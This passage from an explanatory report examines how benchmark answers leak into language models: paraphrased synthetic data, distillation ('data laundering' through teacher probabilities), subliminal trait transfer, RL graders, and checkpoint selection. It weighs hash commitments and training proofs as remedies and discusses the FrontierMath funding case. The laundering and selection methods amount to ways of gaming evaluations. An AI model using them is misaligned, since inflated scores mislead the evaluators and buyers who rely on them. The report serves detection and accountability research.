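To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 model-written variants of 125 questions from a reasoning test called MuSR. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those 125 questions than models fine-tuned on clean data. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other MuSR questions, so they had partly learned how to solve that type of puzzle. On ZebraLogic, another set of puzzles, training on variants raised scores little or not at all, and one type of variant lowered them by almost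 9 points.

A better filter would help. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (Mehta, 2025) reports that existing detectors reach an F1 score of only 0.17 to 0.49 on synthetic text that resembles a benchmark in meaning, while a detector that also compares meanings and patterns of reasoning reaches 0.76. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of contaminated items found. About a quarter of the alarms from a detector that scores 0.76 might be false, and it might miss about a quarter of the contaminated items, so it couldn't prove that B was absent.

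For each synthetic document, the trainer can also log the source page, the prompt, the random seed and a hash of the generator's weights. A verifier with access to the generator could then regenerate a sample and compare it with the corpus. The verifier could also search the prompts to catch a trainer who had pasted B's questions into them.

If the model that generated the synthetic text is secret, its developer could prove cryptographically that the model wrote the text. At the 53 tokens per second that Attestable claims, proving the origin of a trillion synthetic tokens would take about 5.2 million chip-hours and cost roughly $10 million. Attestation by protected hardware would probably cost much less.

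These records show which model wrote the text, but not what that model was trained on. A timestamp showing that its weights existed before anyone wrote B would rule out training on B's new questions. Without such a timestamp, the model needs its own proof of training.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In distillation, a student model trains on the output of a teacher model, which can be text or the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible answer. The probabilities contain more information. If a teacher gives 70% to answer C, 20% to A and 5% to each of the others, the student learns which answer the teacher rates most likely and which wrong answer is most plausible.

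Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, used this method to pass a benchmark's answers from a teacher model to a student. They trained the teacher on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The student, a two-layer version of the early language model BERT, trained on 20,000 medical exam questions with the teacher's probabilities for each option, and never on the GPQA Diamond questions. It then scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. When the same model trained on medical questions without the teacher, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

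The content of the medical questions was only partly responsible. The student still scored 57% when every answer option was replaced with random characters, and 50% when all the options were made identical. Searching the text of the student's corpus for B would find nothing, because the leak is in the teacher's probabilities. A declared corpus that lists only the text is therefore incomplete, so the trainer must also commit to the probabilities.

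The leak was smaller in larger language models. A version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights scored 39% after distillation from a contaminated teacher of the same size. *Training on the Test Model* (2024) found a similar effect in models that rank search results, where students of contaminated teachers often did at least as well as students trained in the standard way.

### Learning from a teacher's text

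Many trainers use only the teacher's text, which carries less information. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on GPQA questions and had them answer 3,000 general questions. Four students trained on those answers gained an average of 4.8 points on GPQA Diamond. Other students trained on lists of numbers that the same teachers wrote gained 3.2 points.

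On a test with 198 questions, these gains are only nine or ten more correct answers for the general text and six for the numbers. For the smallest student, the researchers also tried a teacher that hadn't trained on GPQA. With general text, the contaminated teacher's student got ten more questions right than the clean teacher's student. With numbers, the difference was three questions. Most of the results come from a single run, so the evidence that GPQA answers passed through numbers is weak.

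The difference with numbers was larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the contaminated teacher's student scored 8.9 points higher than the clean teacher's. But the contaminated teacher had trained on ARC's practice questions, not its test questions, so it may have passed on a skill rather than leaked answers.

The idea of using numbers came from a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues on what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, although its training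 data never mentions them.

One explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it chooses, and that a similar student can't learn those choices without also picking up some of the preference. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they left out of training the numbers on which the teacher and student would have differed.

Researchers disagree about when this happens. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student generally had to start from the same base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect between different models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant effects even between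 models with different designs and pretraining data, if they split text into tokens similarly.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how the trainer fine-tunes and tests the student. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (the rank is the 8 in the earlier 4,096 × 8 matrix) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it received the same opening instruction as in training, and in 13% without it. The original model mentioned wolves in 9%.

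A skill can also pass to a student in this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters in words and then answered ordinary instructions. In one setup, a student with the same base model trained on these answers and reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, 32.5 percentage points above the base model. A student with a different base model gained almost nothing. Passing on a skill is closer to benchmark contamination than passing on a fondness for cats, but a general skill may pass more easily than the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions.

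Starting the student from a different base model would therefore reduce the risk but not remove it. The trainer should also declare every model that generated any of the training data, even if the data looks unrelated to B.

### A chain of three models

Suppose a closed model, Alpha, trained on B. A second developer trained Beta on Alpha's answers, and the trainer in the running example used Beta's answers to train Gamma. To show that Gamma learned nothing from B, the verifier would need the following:

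1. For Gamma, a corpus root, a proof of training, a proof that B is absent, and evidence that the declared answers came from Beta's committed weights.
2. For Beta, the same evidence, with Alpha as the source of the answers.
3. For Alpha, the same evidence about its own corpus and any teachers it had.

If Alpha's developer refuses to take part, the verifier can establish everything about Gamma and Beta and still not know whether B's answers reached Gamma. Publishing Alpha's weights wouldn't solve this, because the verifier needs evidence about Alpha's training data.

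A leak can pass through several models in such a chain. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov and colleagues used each student as the teacher of the next. The original teacher scored 95% on GPQA Diamond. When the students learned only from their teachers' probabilities, the first scored 75%, the second 73% and the fifth 72%. When they also learned from the correct answers to the medical questions, scores fell faster, from 71% for the first student to 54% for the fifth, which is still far above guessing.

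The number of proofs grows quickly if models have several teachers. If Gamma had three teachers and each of those had three, the claim would depend on 13 models. Mansurov and colleagues suggest using teachers with known training data to prevent accidental leaks, which would rule out most closed models.

If the developer also proved that the answers came from Alpha's weights, an early timestamp on those weights would again rule out B's new questions without revealing the corpus. The verifier would still have to check the prompts and whether Alpha could search the web when it answered.

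### Rewards instead of a fixed corpus

Reinforcement learning usually follows the main training run. The model writes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task, and a grader scores them. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes training text during the run, so the trainer can't log the text's Merkle root beforehand. For the same reason, the trainer can't use the defence of Choi and colleagues, which derives the random seed from the training data before the run starts. Deriving a new seed from each round of rollouts wouldn't restore this defence, because the trainer would already know the current weights when it produced the rollouts.

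Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that pretraining still used more computation than any other stage of developing frontier models, but that the models' capabilities depended increasingly on reinforcement learning. That is consistent with reinforcement learning using nearly as much computation as pretraining. If reinforcement learning used a tenth as much computation as a $100 million pretraining run, replaying it in full would cost about $10 million.

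Tests on the finished model are also less reliable for this stage. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* explains that pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning raise the probability a model gives to its training text, and that existing tests look for this effect. Reinforcement learning rewards a result instead of a particular text. It also makes a model more certain of its answers, even on questions it hasn't seen, so certainty about B's answers is weak evidence of contamination. The 2025 paper claims to be the first systematic study of detecting contamination from this stage.

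### Committing to prompts, graders and rollouts

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer commit to the random seeds, the rollouts, the grader and a reference model, a frozen copy that keeps the trained model from changing too much. The trainer should also commit to the prompts and practice environments, because they could contain B's questions.

| What the trainer commits to | When | What the verifier can check |
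|---|---|---|
| Prompts and practice environments | Before this stage | Whether they contain B |
| Starting weights and reference model | Before this stage | Whether they match the model from pretraining |
| Grader, including its answer files or weights | Before this stage | What it rewards |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | Before this stage | Whether the model wrote the declared rollouts |
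| Rollouts, scores and new weights | During each round | Whether the updates follow from the scores |

The seeds matter because a model chooses each word partly at random. Suppose it gives "seven" a probability of 60% and "eight" a probability of 40%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "seven" if the number is below 0.6. If the committed seed gives 0.71, the model must write "eight", and a replay with the same weights and prompt will give the same word. The trainer therefore can't insert a passage from B and claim that the model wrote it.

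The replay has to be exact, because a tiny difference in a probability could change one word and everything that follows. If the model uses outside tools, such as a search engine, the trainer also has to record what they returned.

Nobody has built this full design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where the grader can be a short program that compares an answer with a key or runs tests.

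A reward model is a neural network that rates answers. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that proves that a committed reward model gave a particular score. For models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Even at 50 seconds each, proving a million scores one after another would take about 19 months, so a trainer would probably prove only a sample.

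The proof starts from the numbers that represent the text, so the verifier has to check separately that these numbers match the prompt and answer. The proof also doesn't show how the provider trained the reward model.

### Graders that hold the answers

A model can learn B's answers from a grader even if the answers don't appear in any prompt. If the model guesses at random on a question with four options, it has a 90% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight attempts. The grader rewards correct attempts, so the model becomes more likely to choose that option again.

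A pass-or-fail score reveals at most one bit, and the answers to 1,000 four-option questions amount to 2,000 bits, so a few thousand scores could in principle reveal all of B's answers. If the prompts contain the questions, searching the prompts will find them. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test questions in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Outsiders could find this error only because the Olmo team publishes its data, and the team has since corrected it. A commitment to the pretraining corpus alone wouldn't have covered those questions.

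A reward model that trained on B is harder to detect. Suppose one of B's questions asks which metal speeds up a certain reaction. The reward model might give higher scores to any chemistry answer that names that metal, even when the prompt asks something different. No prompt would match B, and every score could be a correct output of the committed reward model. The verifier would therefore also need evidence about the reward model's training data, as it would for a teacher.

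Clean reinforcement learning doesn't remove an earlier leak either. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* also applied it to the contaminated models described above, and in the larger ones it turned part of the leak into more general gains.

### Choosing models by their scores

Trainers save many checkpoints and compare many data mixtures. If they keep whichever version scores highest on B, the benchmark influences the released model even though none of its questions enters the training data.

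Suppose a trainer has 20 equally good candidates, each with a true accuracy of 60% on questions like B's. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 will be about 63% on average. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so selecting among them would usually raise the score by less. The selected candidate would still be expected to score about 60% on a new set of questions.

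Choosing a data mixture can have a more lasting effect. If B contains many chemistry questions, the trainer may find that doubling the share of chemistry textbooks gives the best score. The model will then be better at chemistry, but its score on B will overstate how much it has improved elsewhere. The trainer could even train a classifier to pick web pages that resemble B's questions. In both cases, the trainer could still commit to the resulting corpus, prove every training step and prove that B is absent from it.

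Selection reveals much less about B than a grader can. Choosing one of 20 candidates provides at most 4.3 bits, far too few to convey many answers. But a gain of two or three points can change a model's position on a leaderboard.

Valid proofs of training can't expose this choice, just as they can't expose a trainer who picks the best of several random seeds. Protected hardware could log the tests that a trainer runs on it, but couldn't show that the trainer ran no others elsewhere. It is easier to make the selection harmless. B's author could publish 500 questions for trainers to use during development and keep the other 500 private, then test only the committed weights on the private half. Reporting a second benchmark from the same field, as Spiesberger and colleagues advise, would also help expose gains specific to B. If the score on B rises and the other doesn't, the trainer may have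 selected the model for B or trained it on something close to B.

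## Why developers have not adopted verifiable commitments

Building a Merkle tree over 15 trillion tokens costs less than four dollars, and anyone can put its root in a public log. Yet neither Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which describes the data behind Claude Opus 5, nor OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a corpus root, a signed list of datasets or a proof of training. Two documents are weak evidence about the whole industry, and either company could have published a root elsewhere, for example in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a release.

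### What developers publish instead

Anthropic's summary follows a form for models on the EU market. The form lists sizes in broad bands, and Anthropic ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text, which could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion. The summary names Common Crawl, GitHub and Hugging Face as sources of public data, but not the private datasets obtained from other companies. It also lists users' chats, physical texts, and synthetic data from unreleased models. Anthropic wrote "Not applicable" in the optional box for other information about data processing. Benchmark B's author could learn from this summary that Opus 5 trained on web pages, but not whether any of those pages contained B.

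Developers describe decontamination, the removal of benchmark questions from training data, in their system cards, as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an outsider's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic filters the whole corpus but some leakage is inevitable. For images, Anthropic uses perceptual hashes, which give similar values for similar pictures. For the programming test SWE-bench, a Claude model compares each answer with the official fix and rates how likely it is that the model being tested had memorised it. *Section 6*, from the same site, reports that the gains on SWE-bench persisted at every threshold for this rating, and that Anthropic left out another test, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve its doubts about contamination. These checks are useful, but outsiders can't repeat the filtering without the corpus.

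A developer can also be mistaken about what data it trained on. The changelog in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement about which data from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, the model had trained on. The mistake probably had little effect on the reported scores, because they came from a semi-private set of puzzles, but a signed list of datasets would have made it easier to catch.

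Fully open projects such as Pythia and Olmo offer much more because they publish the data itself, which anyone can hash and search. This access let outsiders find the apparent mistake in Pythia's documentation and the test questions in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

Liu and Sharma run a public leaderboard for their Training Witnesses system, which is a middle option between publishing training data and asking readers to trust the developer. To take part, a developer adds a few lines to its training program and streams a record of the training run to the site. The site also lists runs without a verified record, and readers have to trust the developer about those. Liu and Sharma consider the system ready for academic and open-weight models, but it doesn't cover models available only through an online service, and many frontier developers sell their models that way.

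### Which obstacles apply to a hash

Most explanations for the lack of commitments are inferred from developers' incentives, and several explain the lack of full proofs much better than the lack of hashes.

| Explanation | Basis | Against a salted hash | Against a full proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | Inferred | Weak | Moderate |
| Copyright suits | Inferred | Strong | Strong |
| Engineering cost and slower training | Documented | Negligible | Very strong |
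| Corpora that change during a run | Documented for Opus 5 | Weak | Moderate |
| No accepted standard or verifier | Partly documented | Moderate | Strong |
| Little reward from customers | Inferred, with some support | Moderate | Strong |
| Benefit of inflated scores | Inferred | Weak | Unknown |

Copyright is probably the best reason for developers to avoid publishing even a hash of their training data. Authors and publishers have sued several AI developers over that data. A plaintiff can learn nothing from a salted root alone, but a court can order a developer to hand over its files, and the plaintiff could then check them against the root. The developer couldn't supply a cleaned copy or claim to have used a different version. A cautious lawyer might advise against creating such a record even if the developer believes it acted lawfully.

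The same record can help a developer accused of training on a book it never used. If the developer had kept the data and the salts, it could prove that the book isn't in the committed corpus. Legal risk should therefore deter developers most when they know or fear that the corpus contains something they had no right to use.

Secrecy is a weaker objection, because a competitor can't learn the mix of sources from a salted root. It matters more once the developer answers questions about the corpus, since each answer reveals a little. Anthropic's silence about its private datasets is consistent with wanting to keep them secret, though its contracts with suppliers might also require that silence.

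When a corpus keeps changing, a hash of it becomes less useful but not much harder to produce. Anthropic reports that it collected some of Opus 5's data as late as July 2026 and released the model on 23 July. The company could have logged an amendment for the late data with almost no extra work. But the date of a final hash made in July wouldn't show that the corpus excluded benchmarks published before then, which include nearly every test a buyer would recognise.

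Customers may not value a root much either. OpenAI's announcement quotes people at the software company Cognition and the trading firm Jane Street praising Astra's results on their companies' internal tests. OpenAI chose those endorsements, so they are weak evidence about customers in general, but they suggest that some large buyers test models on their own work. A buyer who does that has little use for proof about a public benchmark.

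### Which obstacles apply to a full proof

Nobody can yet produce a full proof for a frontier model. At current overheads, a zero-knowledge proof of every training step would cost around $100 billion for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. Exact replay is far cheaper, but it requires the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. If the fixed order slowed a 67-day run by 8%, the run would finish more than five days later, and on a $100 million run the extra chip time would cost about $8 million.

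Reuel and colleagues warn that the technical tools needed to carry out governance proposals often do not exist. Without an agreed format, a developer would have to invent its own proof and persuade someone to check it. The absence of full proofs is therefore not evidence that developers are hiding something.

A wish to hide contamination doesn't explain well why developers don't publish hashes, because a developer that trained on B could just as easily log the root of a clean corpus. That motive would explain resistance to replay or attested training, but honest developers also have good reasons to refuse those, so a refusal is weak evidence of motive.

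### FrontierMath and a verbal agreement

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of them. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and that Epoch disclosed this only on the day OpenAI unveiled o3. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors, and the post's author believed that most of them expected the questions to stay fully private.

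In January 2025, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI can see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising.

That statement doesn't cover whether OpenAI may train on the problems. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote of a "verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". When Fortune published its article, OpenAI hadn't answered a question about whether it had used its access. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought o3's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for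 it until it ran its own test.

Some readers urged Epoch to get its agreement with OpenAI in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians replied that a written agreement wouldn't be very reassuring, because it wasn't clear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept to it, and because people often train on data without noticing.

A commitment would have helped with part of this. If OpenAI had logged a root for o3's corpus before Epoch delivered the first problems, the dates would have shown that the declared corpus couldn't contain them. If it had logged the root later, it could still have proved that none of the 300 problems appeared in the corpus word for word. Such a proof normally requires the benchmark's author to reveal the questions to the trainer, but OpenAI already had them. Neither approach would have ruled out training on undeclared data, and a word-for-word check would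 have missed reworded problems.

Several people in the discussion also worried that OpenAI could run the test on many small models and checkpoints and keep whichever scored best. Even a perfect proof of training wouldn't have answered this complaint. Glazer wrote that OpenAI's access had allowed it to evaluate o3 in-house, and the verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covers only training. A commitment to a corpus also wouldn't have told the contributors who was paying for their work.

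Besiroglu described Epoch's holdout set as if it already existed, while Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. If Epoch had logged a salted hash of each holdout problem as each one was finished, the dates would have shown who was right without revealing the problems.

### What the holdout set has shown since

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still see the questions in the holdout set. A developer that has the questions could hire mathematicians to solve them. Epoch was stricter with Tier 4, a later set of harder problems. OpenAI has 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withholds the questions and solutions for the other 20.

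Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Solved of the 28 problems OpenAI has | Solved of the 20 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

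If OpenAI had trained heavily on the solutions it holds, the models should have done better on the 28 problems. They did worse each time, which is fairly good evidence against such training. The evidence would be stronger if the two groups were known to be equally hard. If the withheld problems are easier, a small benefit from training on the others could go unnoticed.

On the original problems, now called Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 for which OpenAI has the solutions and 42% of the 53 for which it doesn't. Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 percentage points, so the 53-problem holdout set can reliably reveal training on the solutions only if that training raises the score by around 15 points or more.

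A holdout set also becomes less secure each time somebody uses it. Epoch AI had technical trouble with its usual software, so it tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. This sent the withheld questions through OpenAI's servers, though nothing suggests that OpenAI kept them.

Epoch's corrections may provide another check. Epoch corrected 135 problems across all the tiers in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If a correction changed the answer, a model that still gives the old one may have seen the old solution. M3.1 Flash's outdated answer raised a similar suspicion in the MiniMax case. The model might also have made the same mistake as the problem's author, so it would need to give the old answer on several problems for this to be meaningful evidence.

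### Fresh questions as a cheaper substitute

The holdout results suggest an argument against trying to prove what is in a corpus at all. A buyer wants to know how well a model handles problems it hasn't seen, and an evaluator can measure that directly with new questions. This works whether a leak came through a forum thread, a teacher model, a grader or the choice of a checkpoint, and the developer doesn't have to record its training or reveal anything about its data.

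New questions also cost far less than a full proof. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Replaying a tenth of a frontier training run would cost several times as much and would not measure how well the model does mathematics.

Developers and commentators already rely on tests released after a model's training cut-off. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 69.3 for the previous model. The exam opened on 21 March 2026, after the model's cut-off, and the commentary concludes that this rules out contamination.

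The conclusion depends on the developer's stated cut-off date, which must cover all the training data, including data for later fine-tuning. A timestamped root hash of the corpus and another of the final weights would let outsiders check that date. They would take almost no computation to produce, so they work well alongside a fresh test.

Fresh tests also stop being fresh as newer models are trained on later data. The olympiad problems were new for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic collected data for Opus 5 until four months after the exam. A fair comparison of the two models would need another exam of the same difficulty, which is hard to write.

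OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from flaws dated June to August 2026, and Astra scored 39.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Both models may have benefited from exposure to the older flaws, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The scores can't separate these explanations, but evidence about the training data could.

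Epoch AI has tried to avoid leaked answers by using unsolved problems. Its *About FrontierMath* explains that it picks problems that have resisted serious attempts by mathematicians and whose solutions a computer can check. No solution exists for a model to memorise, and if a developer trained a model against the checking program until it found one, the result would still be new mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the organisation sells access to the checking programs and commits not to give any one company exclusive access, unlike its arrangement with OpenAI for the earlier problems.

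Unsolved problems are less useful for comparing ordinary models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them when Epoch AI tested it, and a test can't rank models if most of them score zero. A problem also can't be reused once it has been solved.

For someone choosing between models, new test questions are usually more useful than proofs about the training data, especially if a logged root confirms the dates. Proofs matter more when comparable new questions are hard to write, or when the dispute is about the data itself, as in a copyright case.

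### Pressures that could change the position

Outside auditors could provide evidence about training data with much less computation. An auditor who can read the corpus under a confidentiality agreement doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof that B is absent and can search the files directly, including for paraphrases. The developer would first log the corpus root. The auditor would then recompute the root from the files, run the search, and sign a statement naming both the root and the result. The public would have to trust the auditor, who would still need replay or attestation to show that the model came from those files.

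Regulators could ask for a root with very little change to existing disclosure requirements. The EU form that Anthropic filled in already requires the latest date on which a developer collected data. Regulators could add a root and a timestamp beside that date, which an inspector could check later. A developer could also volunteer a root now, in the optional box that Anthropic marked "Not applicable".

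Research on verifying international agreements also supports the development of verifiable commitments, since it needs many of the same tools, such as committed records, repeatable training and a verifier whom both sides accept. However, governments worry mainly about large undeclared training runs, and methods that can find a hidden run may never become sensitive enough to find 1,000 benchmark questions in the training data.

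Leaderboard operators could act sooner than governments by labeling every score according to whether the developer had logged its corpus and weights before the test. Liu and Sharma's site already separates verified runs from the rest. Developers in MiniMax's position would gain the most, because a small company accused of training on a test currently has almost no way to disprove the accusation.
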